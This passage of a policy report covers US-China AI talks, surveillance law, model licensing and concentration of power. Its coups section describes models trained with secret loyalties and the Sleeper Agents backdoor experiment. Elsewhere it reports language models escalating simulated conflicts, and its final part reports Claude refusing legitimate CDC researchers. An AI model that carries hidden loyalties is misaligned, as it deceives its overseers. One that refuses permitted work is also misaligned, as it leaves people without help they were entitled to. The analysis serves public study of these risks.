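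In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China analyst Paul Triolo says that the United States and China would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. The two countries would then have to agree on when to tell each other. The United States has no such federal rule, so the White House might learn of an incident too late to warn anyone.

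The Chinese side seems to have wanted more detail from the November round. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, called for a shared definition of major risks, deadlines for reporting incidents, consequences for failing to report them, and a say for more countries. Bessent's public aims were milder. In a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in command of them.

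Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, a change for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China win. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody explained what the guardrails would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

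Bessent said the presidents had agreed that AI should not authorise major military operations on its own. Fujimoto and Benz describe simulations that show why this matters. Five language models played military or foreign policy leaders, and all tended to escalate conflicts. Most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action.

Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be hard because an inspector who saw an officer approve a strike could not tell whether the officer had considered it or simply accepted the machine's advice.

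No public report has confirmed that the separate exchange between officials took place in November or that it was called off. UDN reported that the two sides had set it for the 27th. An opinion article published on 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described it as due that month.

On 4 December a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman complained that American export controls were creating a "technological iron curtain". Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* adds that Alibaba is training its next leading model on its own chips, and that DeepSeek is reportedly using chips from Huawei. If China comes to rely on its own chips, treaty inspectors could no longer track new chips through a few foreign suppliers and would need access to Chinese factories.

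So far the two governments have agreed to exchange information, which arms controllers call a confidence-building measure, but have accepted no limits on what they may train. Chris McGuire, a former American security official quoted by VOA, thinks their relationship may not allow much more than this. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that an AI arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Exchanging information would still help if it made officials less likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

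### Who would enforce a treaty?

No agency could force the United States or China to obey. Both have nuclear weapons and a veto in the Security Council, so Baruch's plan for automatic punishment is no more realistic now than it was in 1946. But a treaty between rivals can survive without an enforcer if each side knows that the other will stop complying when it finds a violation, which is the only penalty needed in the two-state example. This works only if the rival discovers the violation in time to catch up, which is difficult when a few months of secret progress might matter. Fujimoto and Benz also warn that the technology may move on while diplomats are still negotiating.

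Governments also fear, with good reason, that inspectors will be spies. In the 1990s American intelligence agencies used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping. An inspector in a data centre might learn how a company trains its models, or help someone steal the models. Monitoring devices could reduce this risk if they reported only whether a site was within the limit, and if both sides could examine them before use. Each government would still have to trust that the other had not hidden something in the devices.

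Another fear is that an international authority might have too much control. If one laboratory held the world's only advanced AI, a country that disliked its decisions would have no alternative. An ordinary treaty can let members leave. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. An AI treaty could require longer notice and keep inspectors in place during that period, so that rivals had time to respond. Countries could then still leave if the authority governed badly, but the same right would help a country that wanted to race to build advanced AI.

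### Countries without frontier developers

Most countries would have little say in a bargain between the United States and China. When an American directive led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 in June 2026, users in India lost the model along with everyone else, and Indian officials had no part in the decision. A company in Bengaluru that had built a product on the model could not have prepared for the shutdown.

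Countries such as India could protect themselves against losing access to foreign AI by building their own models, which is expensive, or by using open-weight models, which no foreign government can switch off. Restricting access therefore encourages other countries to adopt open-weight models, which are the hardest to contain. A treaty could reduce that pressure by guaranteeing members access to useful AI, but the United States would need to honour the guarantee even during a security scare.

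*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines what AI middle powers have done on their own. It defines these as places with no frontier developer but some influence over how people use and regulate AI. Only 22% of the provisions in the study were in binding law. Outside the European Union, no jurisdiction studied legally required a model's developer to evaluate it, and almost none of the bodies set up to evaluate models could act on their findings.

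The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues set out to test, thinks these countries should concentrate on how people use AI, because they cannot force American developers to change their models. Rules in a large market might still have some effect. A developer can sell the same model everywhere and prepare extra paperwork for Europe, but if a rule requires a safety measure inside the model, applying that measure worldwide may be cheaper than maintaining two versions.

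Some middle powers also control things that the great powers need. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes machines that produce advanced chips, and its foreign minister opposes an American bill to further restrict exports of such equipment to China. He and his Chinese counterpart also backed international rules on military AI and a role for the United Nations, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. Australia, where an OpenAI agent had entered the Medicare portal, agreed in November to set up its own AI dialogue with China, according to UDN's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制*.

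China says the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). That would give smaller countries a voice, but the UN cannot inspect an American or Chinese data centre without that government's permission. Middle powers could still supply inspectors and laboratories that neither great power controls, which might make a future agreement easier for both to accept.

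## What would monitoring and licensing cost in privacy and free expression?

Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre without learning anything about the people who use them, but other controls on AI depend on information about people. A cloud company that checks its customers has to know who they are, and a developer that looks for misuse has to examine at least some of what users type.

### From chips to people

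A customer check can expose someone a chip register would miss, and a log of what users ask can expose someone the customer check would miss, but each step also collects more information about people who have done nothing wrong.

People discuss their illnesses, debts and marriages with chatbots. A developer that keeps these conversations to catch weapon-makers also holds a record that police, lawyers and spies may want. In May 2025 a magistrate judge hearing The New York Times' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order was unrelated to safety and lasted about four months.

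A company can't hand over data it doesn't have. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an overview from the news site anoni.net, describes a grand jury subpoena that the messaging service Signal received in October. Signal could supply only the time the user created the account and the date of the last connection. A duty to monitor users increases the data that can be demanded, because a developer that must spot misuse building up over several weeks has to keep several weeks of conversations. AI companies also can't easily copy Signal's encryption, since the model has to read a question to answer it.

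Banking shows how customer checks can grow. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. The threshold dates from the early 1970s, when $10,000 was worth more than $70,000 in today's money, so the rule now covers much more ordinary business. A fixed compute threshold would similarly cover more customers as computing became cheaper. Financial firms must also report anything suspicious, and in the 2023 financial year they filed about 4.6 million such reports. A bank can be fined for missing a criminal but rarely suffers for reporting an innocent customer, so it reports when in doubt. AI developers with a similar duty would have the same incentive to over-report.

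### The arithmetic of rare threats

Suppose one person in a million is planning an attack. A detector flags 99% of these people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. The chance that a flag is right depends on the share of people who are threats (p), the share of threats the detector catches (s) and the share of other people it wrongly flags (f):

chance that a flag is right = (p × s) ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

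(0.000001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.999999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.001

In a population of 340 million, the detector would catch about 337 of the 340 real threats but raise some 340,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in a thousand would be correct.

Catching every threat would add only three people to the 337. Lowering the false alarm rate helps much more, and so does rechecking everyone the first check flags.

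| Method | Threats caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check that wrongly flags 0.1% of others | 337 | 340,000 | 0.1% |
| One check that wrongly flags 0.001% of others | 337 | 3,400 | 9% |
| Two checks at 0.1%, with unrelated errors | 333 | 340 | 49% |
| Two checks, but the second clears only 90% of false alarms | 333 | 34,000 | 1% |

The second check works well only if it uses new information. If software flags a toxicology student for asking about nerve agents, another program reading the same questions will probably flag her too. Her university could clear her at once, but an investigator would have to look into her life to find out where she studies. At two hours per flagged person, the first round of checks would take 680,000 hours, a year's work for about 340 investigators.

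Starting with a smaller, riskier group also helps. If one in a thousand of its members is a threat, about half the people the original detector flags will be threats. This is a good reason to screen buyers of dangerous DNA sequences instead of the whole population.

A system that monitors a chatbot has many chances to make a mistake about the same person. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent conversations at random, someone who has 1,000 of them in a year has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Bostrom's freedom tags, which would listen all day, would have even more chances to make a mistake. A false alarm that leads a chatbot to refuse one question does far less harm than one that leads to a police raid. Attackers may also learn to evade detection, which would reduce the number of threats caught but not the number of false alarms.

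### Two programmes and two verdicts

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed two secret surveillance programmes. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, examined both, with access to classified documents.

Under the first programme, the NSA collected records of nearly every American's phone calls, showing who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014) recommended ending the programme. The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had "made a concrete difference" to a counterterrorism investigation (Los Angeles Times, *Advisory panel calls for end to bulk collection of U.S. phone records*, 2014). In seven years the records had helped to identify one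 terrorist, and the board thought the police would have found him anyway (Perez, 2014). All five members agreed that the programme had not proved useful for finding unknown terrorists, but only a majority thought it broke the law (EPIC, *Oversight Board Calls for End of NSA Telephone Records Program*, 2014).

Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. Phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could request those linked to a suspect. The board later found that this replacement cost about $100 million over four years and led to one significant investigation.

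The second programme, under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), lets agencies obtain the emails, calls and messages of foreigners abroad from American companies. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2014) found the programme valuable and effective. The board thought its core was lawful and saw no evidence of intentional abuse.

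The phone programme covered almost everyone, but under Section 702 an analyst must first pick a foreigner likely to have useful intelligence and give the company that person's email address or phone number. The agency therefore searches a group in which real threats are much more common, so the board's verdicts are what we would expect from the base-rate formula.

The board's findings are still judgements by five people who relied heavily on classified briefings, and outsiders cannot check them. The board also had no good way to count attackers who gave up because they feared surveillance. Even on Section 702, it warned that some features came "close to the line of constitutional reasonableness", in a passage that Just Security reproduces. These features included the unknown volume of Americans' messages that the agencies collected and the way officials searched them.

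### Section 702 in late 2026

When a foreign target writes to someone in Ohio, the agencies collect both sides of the correspondence. They had about 350,000 targets in 2025, up from about 89,000 in 2013. The FBI can then search without a warrant for an American's name or email address in the collected messages.

The official count of such searches has fallen sharply. *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, a government fact sheet, gives 119,383 FBI searches for Americans in 2022, 57,094 in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. The FBI had tightened its approval rules, and Congress wrote them into law in 2024. These rules probably account for much of the fall, but Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center testified that the true number may be much higher because the FBI does not track all its searches (Goitein 2026). Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless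 FISA Surveillance?*, a critical account based on press reports, describes an unpublished court ruling against the agencies for using filters to pull up Americans' messages without logging this as a search.

Officials have misused the searches before. In November, more than two dozen advocacy groups sent Congress a letter listing searches for protesters, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*.

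Some groups want officials to get a warrant before they search data collected under Section 702 for information about Americans. CSIS's *Section 702* argues that the government does not need a warrant to read what it already lawfully holds. It gives the example of the FBI looking at the tax returns of someone it suspects of tax fraud. A federal appeals court instead compared these searches to searching a phone that police lawfully seized during an arrest, which still requires a warrant.

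In February 2025, in *United States v. Hasbajrami*, a lower court became the first to require a warrant for these searches, but it still let prosecutors use the evidence because the agents had followed the rules of the time. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) notes that the secret court that supervises the programme had ruled the other way in 2024. The case was on appeal again in March 2026.

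The comparison with a phone is more convincing, because people expect the government to read their tax returns but not their letters to relatives abroad. But requiring a warrant would hinder threat assessments, because agencies often search for information about an American as the first step, before they have the evidence a judge would require. An exception for emergencies would reduce this problem, but officials could stretch it.

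Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026. The House had voted to extend it to 2029, but the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking up the bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. Collection has continued because existing court authorisations stay in force until they run out, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains. The current one ends on 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, which could mean 350,000 applications a year, more than any court could hear.

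Supporters of Section 702 say that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from it. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that leading Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew it before the new Congress meets in January. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to include the renewal in the annual defence bill. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified that month that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, but he feared that companies might stop complying.

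AI makes the dispute more urgent by reducing the cost of searching. If an analyst takes a minute to read an email, reading a million emails takes more than eight years of full-time work. If an AI model costs $1 for every million word-fragments it reads, and each email contains 500, reading the same emails would cost $500.

Most limits on searches also assume that an official enters somebody's name. An AI model could instead read everything and list the people who hold a certain opinion. It is unclear whether the present rules would treat this as a search for each of those people. Congress could settle the question by counting a search for each American whose messages a system reports on, whatever the official typed.

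### Function creep

A power or database created for one purpose often comes to serve others, which critics call function creep. Section 702 grew out of a secret programme to find terrorists, which President George W. Bush approved after the attacks of 11 September 2001. By 2014 it also covered weapons of mass destruction. The secret court has since approved its use against drug trafficking, according to ExecutiveGov.

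The law Congress passed in 2024 restricted FBI searches but also widened the range of American companies that the government can compel to help. Goitein calls that range "dizzying", and it probably includes companies that store chatbot conversations.

Elisebeth Collins Cook, a member of the oversight board in 2014, thought Section 702 was working properly. She still supported limits on searches to stop it "transforming over time" into a way to watch Americans, FedScoop reported. Her reasoning applies well to AI logs, because a government that runs a system responsibly can still leave behind a database that a less scrupulous successor could easily abuse.

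*Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, by Barez, Friend and colleagues, collects examples of function creep in relatively liberal democracies. Amazon's Ring doorbell business had more than 1,300 partnerships with American police forces before it paused its portal for police requests in 2024. The Dutch government scored people for the risk of welfare fraud with SyRI, a system whose workings it kept secret. These examples don't show how often function creep happens, because Barez and colleagues looked for failures and did not count the systems that stayed within their limits. Democracies have also ended some such programmes. A Dutch court stopped SyRI in 2020 because the public could not check how it worked, and Congress closed the bulk phone programme.

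### Do people read and say less?

Surveillance can change what people do even if no official ever looks at their records, which lawyers call a chilling effect. The oversight board warned that journalists' sources might stay silent for fear that phone records would expose them, according to Rappler.

Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, looked for such an effect in *Chilling Effects* (2016). He chose 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as "car bomb" and "Taliban", using a list of keywords that the Department of Homeland Security monitored on social media. He then compared their page views before and after Snowden's disclosures in June 2013, over a total of 32 months. Views had been rising before the disclosures, but fell by about 20% after them and then tended to decline.

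Other events could have changed how many people wanted to read about terrorism, so Penney compared Wikipedia articles on less sensitive subjects, which did not show the same fall. But he counted page views, not people, and could not ask readers why they stayed away. The study is good evidence that publicity about surveillance discouraged some lawful reading, but weaker evidence of how much or for how long.

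Economists have studied the more lasting effects of surveillance in East Germany, where the Stasi, the secret police, had about 190,000 informers in a population of 16 million. Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch, in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of district borders. The counties were otherwise similar, but some answered to Stasi offices that recruited many more informers. After reunification, people in counties with more informers trusted one another and public institutions less. They also had lower incomes and more unemployment.

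The comparison across borders makes it more likely that the informers caused the difference, but a log of chatbot conversations would not necessarily have the same effect. Stasi informers were colleagues, friends and sometimes relatives, and their reports could end someone's career or send them to prison. The study is a better guide to what happens when a state uses its records to punish dissent than to the effect of a narrow safety check.

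Logging chatbot conversations could discourage people from asking about dangerous things even when they have good reasons, such as a nurse who wants to know which medicines are lethal together. Researchers could measure this by comparing how many such questions people ask before and after a company announces stricter monitoring, if the company shared the totals.

### Is an AI model speech?

Requiring a licence to release a model raises a different problem, because in the United States the First Amendment protects much of what people publish. The main precedents come from legal disputes over encryption. As a graduate student, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed an arms exporter's licence to publish it, so he sued.

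In *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, a district court held in 1996 that source code, the form in which people write programs, is speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999. It found that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, a government order that stops expression before publication, and objected that they gave officials almost unlimited discretion. The court then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before those judges reached a decision, so *Bernstein* is influential but not binding.

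*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) applies these cases to AI. The paper favours restricting dangerous models, and Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as Barnett does. Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, since engineers write, read and discuss them. They think model weights are probably unprotected, because nobody uses billions of numbers to explain an idea to another person. They compare weights to object code, the version of a program that a machine runs. They think the text a model produces is probably protected as the user's speech.

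Courts are most hostile to orders that forbid publication outright. The government must show that publishing would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. This test comes from the Supreme Court's 1971 decision to let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a judge did stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Mark and Scher think the government would have to meet the same test to classify AI research, and would find that hard while the danger remained speculative.

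They are more optimistic about approval regulation, their term for licences to train or release a model. Courts have accepted licences that affect speech if the rules set clear standards, officials decide promptly, applicants can go to court and the government has to justify a refusal. A compulsory version of the present American release reviews would fail to set clear standards because the criteria are unpublished. Congress would also have to pass a law giving an agency the power to license.

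A review that is called voluntary can still restrict free expression. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court struck down an informal system in which a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered objectionable. The commission could not ban books, but it mentioned possible prosecution in its notices, and the police followed them up. A company that held back a model under similar pressure could rely on the case if a court regarded the model as speech.

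Opponents of licensing think that licensing language models would usually restrict expression. Safety rules for a skyscraper can cover its foundations without touching its decoration, but a language model's function is to produce expression. Training a model to refuse some requests can also change how it answers others, so a compulsory safety test might affect its answers about politics. The Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda, and by similar reasoning the public might have a right to a model's answers whether or not the model counts as a speaker.

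Mark and Scher report most of these objections and reply that a test for dangerous conduct, such as hacking, need not target any opinion. This reply is persuasive for hacking, because an examiner can watch whether the model breaks into a test computer. It is less persuasive for biological weapons, where the danger lies in the text the model produces. In that case, a court might allow the restriction only if it was narrow and served a compelling interest.

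For that case they rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods. But the Court stressed that the ban covered only speech coordinated with those groups, and that people acting independently could still say what they liked. A developer that publishes weights for everyone is not coordinating with terrorists, so the decision supports a ban on helping a known terrorist group use a model much better than it supports a ban on open-weight release.

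No higher court has decided whether model weights or a model's answers are speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, said she was not prepared to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output was speech. A licensing requirement for the most capable models would probably survive a free-speech challenge if the statute had published criteria and quick appeals. Courts would probably strike down a general ban on publishing research, and restrictions on releasing open weights fall somewhere between the two.

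### Proportionality in Europe

The European Convention on Human Rights allows a state to interfere with privacy or expression only where necessary, so judges ask whether the measure is proportionate. They consider whether it can achieve its aim, whether a milder measure would work as well, and whether the benefit justifies the intrusion.

In its final judgment in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a state may intercept communications in bulk to find unknown threats, but found that Britain had broken the European Convention on Human Rights because its safeguards were too weak. A minister, not an independent body, authorised the interception, and the warrants did not specify the kinds of search terms that analysts would use. Barez and colleagues write that the court condemned Britain's bulk interception, which suggests a broader ruling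 than the one it made.

Under this approach, a rule requiring cloud companies to count each customer's chip-hours would be much easier to defend than one requiring them to store every conversation. A government that wanted the conversations would have to explain why the count was not enough. The base-rate calculation also matters, because a detector that raises a thousand false alarms for each real threat is hard to call necessary if a narrower search would find most of the same threats.

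### Would monitoring now avert something harsher?

Supporters of early controls reply that the alternative to modest monitoring may be much harsher monitoring after a disaster. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act within seven weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks, and the NSA began intercepting communications without warrants around the same time. Mark and Scher give examples of governments acting only after a catastrophe. The United States created its aviation regulator after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. An attack with an engineered virus could make voters accept monitoring they would now reject.

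The strength of this reply depends on two probabilities. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI disaster in the next decade, and an 80% chance that harsh surveillance would follow one. Without monitoring, the chance of harsh surveillance is 8%. If targeted monitoring prevents a third of disasters, that falls to about 5.3%.

But the monitoring might grow into harsh surveillance even without a disaster. If the chance of such growth is 5%, the total chance of harsh surveillance rises to about 10%, which is worse than doing nothing. With these figures, monitoring protects liberty only if the chance of such growth is below about 2.8%. This calculation tests only the claim that monitoring protects liberty, and leaves out the great value of preventing the disaster itself.

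The events of 2001 show that a disaster can lead to harsh measures very quickly, but they support only that part of the supporters' argument. Under the 1978 law, the United States already had a system of targeted surveillance, with a court order for each target. The system did not prevent the attacks, and it failed to restrain the response because the president bypassed it. Modest controls can avert harsher ones only by making a disaster less likely, and a government that already has logs and customer records can expand its surveillance faster if a disaster happens anyway.

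Some kinds of monitoring are much easier to justify than others. A check on orders for dangerous DNA could prevent an attack, and a future government could learn little about most citizens from its records. A store of everyone's conversations with AI might help catch a few more attackers, but it would be far more useful to a government that wanted to find its critics. An expiry date on a surveillance law helps less than it seems to. Agencies were still collecting messages under Section 702 months after it had lapsed. A stricter law would stop collection on the day it expired and require the agencies to delete what they no longer had authority to gather.

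## Would central control put too much power in too few hands?

A government that has identified its critics still needs people to arrest them. In the sixteenth century the French writer Étienne de La Boétie argued that a tyrant has only the power his subjects give him, and in 1973 the American political scientist Gene Sharp built a theory of nonviolent resistance on the same idea. Rulers depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can all refuse to cooperate.

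Leaders need other people to carry out their orders, and those people can limit a leader's power by refusing. In March 1920 right-wing officers seized Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Civil servants ignored his orders, workers went on strike across Germany, and he gave up after four days. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to parliament, where members voted within about three hours to end it. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it credited that vote partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. But this check often fails. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and the Chinese leadership sent other units.

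Advanced AI could do the work of people who might refuse orders, which would remove their check on power. It could also make a coup easier to hide. If a coup needed 100 officers and each had a 5% chance of warning someone, the plot would have less than a 1% chance of staying secret. If five people could do it with the help of machines, that chance would be 77%.

### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

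*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes how a very small group, or even one person, might use AI to seize power in an established democracy. The paper is about AI systems that surpass people at most of the relevant tasks.

A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. Some human soldiers may refuse an illegal order, but 10,000 drones running the same model would probably all do the same thing. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want AI systems in government to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. But a system that can refuse an illegal order may also refuse a legal one by mistake.

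Someone inside an AI company could instead train a model to be secretly loyal to them. The model would behave normally in tests, then act for that person once the army or a ministry had installed it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues showed that hidden behaviour can survive safety training. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. A lasting loyalty to one person would be much more complicated than this behaviour.

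Less sophisticated tampering has already happened. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. Users noticed quickly because the change was clumsy. To find subtler changes, Davidson and his co-authors want auditors to examine models for secret loyalties. Auditors would need to start early, because a model with a secret loyalty could pass it on to successors it helped to train.

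A small group might also gain power by having sole access to the best AI. With superhuman help in hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design, they could gain influence until nobody could stop them. The proposed safeguard is to share the most capable systems with several groups that can watch and resist one another. This conflicts with limiting dangerous models to a few trusted users. A developer could reduce the conflict by letting a legislature or a court use the models on the developer's servers, without handing over the weights.

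No army could fight today without people to arm, repair and transport its drones. But a ruler might only need to replace, with machines, the units guarding the capital and the officials whose refusal would stop a coup.

In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one reader argued that such a coup would make it much easier for AI systems to take power for themselves, because the plotters could not easily use other people to control the AI and would have to trust it. If so, a rule that keeps people in charge of weapons protects against both human coups and AI takeovers.

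### How long could a tyranny last?

The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a stable world tyranny should count as a global catastrophe. In his account, past totalitarian regimes weakened mainly because the successors of Stalin and Mao were less committed to the system and relaxed it, and because people could see that other countries were richer and freer. East Germans, for example, watched West German television.

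A totalitarian world government would have no richer neighbours. Caplan thought that technology might also solve the problem of succession, for instance by extending leaders' lives. AI could solve that problem more directly. Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that institutions run by advanced AI could pursue the same goals for millions of years, because a digital system can store its goals exactly and restore them from copies.

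Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance of a world totalitarian government emerging in the next thousand years and lasting for at least a thousand more. Spread evenly, this is about one chance in 20,000 each year. He had no data to base this on, but even a rough figure is useful for judging whether to create a world authority to protect against other disasters. Suppose such an authority cut the chance of civilisation being devastated from 10% to 5%, but had a 6% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. Anyone who thought the two outcomes equally bad should reject it.

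### One national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States government would take charge of the most advanced AI by 2027 or 2028, and that it should. He expected China to steal private companies' model weights and research secrets, because the companies could not defend themselves against a major state without government help. He also thought that a technology with such military power needed a proper chain of command, and that a secure American lead would give researchers time to make the most dangerous systems safe.

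His security argument has some force. If four companies each had a 10% chance of losing their weights in a year, there would be a 34% chance that at least one of them did. A single project with better guards might have a 5% chance. But spies who now divide their time among four companies would all target that project, and a thief would get the work of all the country's best researchers at once.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighs the same proposal. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A single project would end the race between Western companies, but it might make China race harder. It could make security better or worse. Forethought's researchers tentatively oppose a single project, mainly because it would concentrate power.

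Competing companies can test one another's claims, hire one another's unhappy staff and offer customers an alternative. A merged project would lose these checks just as it gained the most powerful AI in the world. Aschenbrenner relies on the American constitution to restrain the government. It has worked for over two centuries, but throughout that time presidents have needed people to carry out their orders, and powerful AI could reduce that need.

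### Control without ownership

Nationalisation, in which the state takes ownership of a company, is slow and conspicuous, and the law can stop it. In 1952 President Truman seized most of America's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no authority to do so.

A government can get much of the same control in other ways.

| Form of control | What the government gains | What can limit it |
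|---|---|---|
| Nationalisation | Ownership, and the right to appoint managers | Congress has to authorise it, and owners can claim compensation |
| Contracts | Models suited to its own purposes | A company can refuse and lose the sale |
| Security rules | Influence over who works on a model and who learns about it | The law or contract behind each rule, though outsiders may not see it |
| Emergency powers | Priority for its orders, or power to restrict a product | Courts, often after the damage |

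Any one of these may be reasonable. Together they could put a privately owned company largely under state direction without Congress ever voting on whether the state should run it. The directive that shut down Fable 5 took effect in 90 minutes and transferred no shares. Gradual control is easier to reverse than nationalisation, because the company keeps its staff and its other customers, but it is much harder for the public to notice.

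### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic tested how far a supplier could resist the American military. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms and could not directly see how the military used the model.

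In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that lawmakers had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would treat Claude as a danger to national security and designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to compel the company to provide it without the restrictions.

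Anthropic refused. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then declared that no military contractor could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic" (Venable, *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns*, 2026).

The formal designations followed on 3 March under two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which reached opposite results. Its supporters included 149 former judges, as well as employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

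| | San Francisco district court | Appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A military procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Must the supplier have hostile intentions? | Yes | No; the dissenting judge thought so |
| Free speech | The government illegally punished Anthropic's criticism | Claim rejected |
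| Position in early December 2026 | Designation blocked | Designation in force; Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, mostly about Anthropic's supposed ability to tamper with Claude after delivery. The government had since conceded that Anthropic had no such access. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic. MeriTalk notes that her ruling left the department free to choose another AI supplier by lawful means.

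The appeals court asked only whether the department's concern was reasonable. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and that Anthropic had objected to a potential military operation. The refusals came from the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic later fixed the problem.

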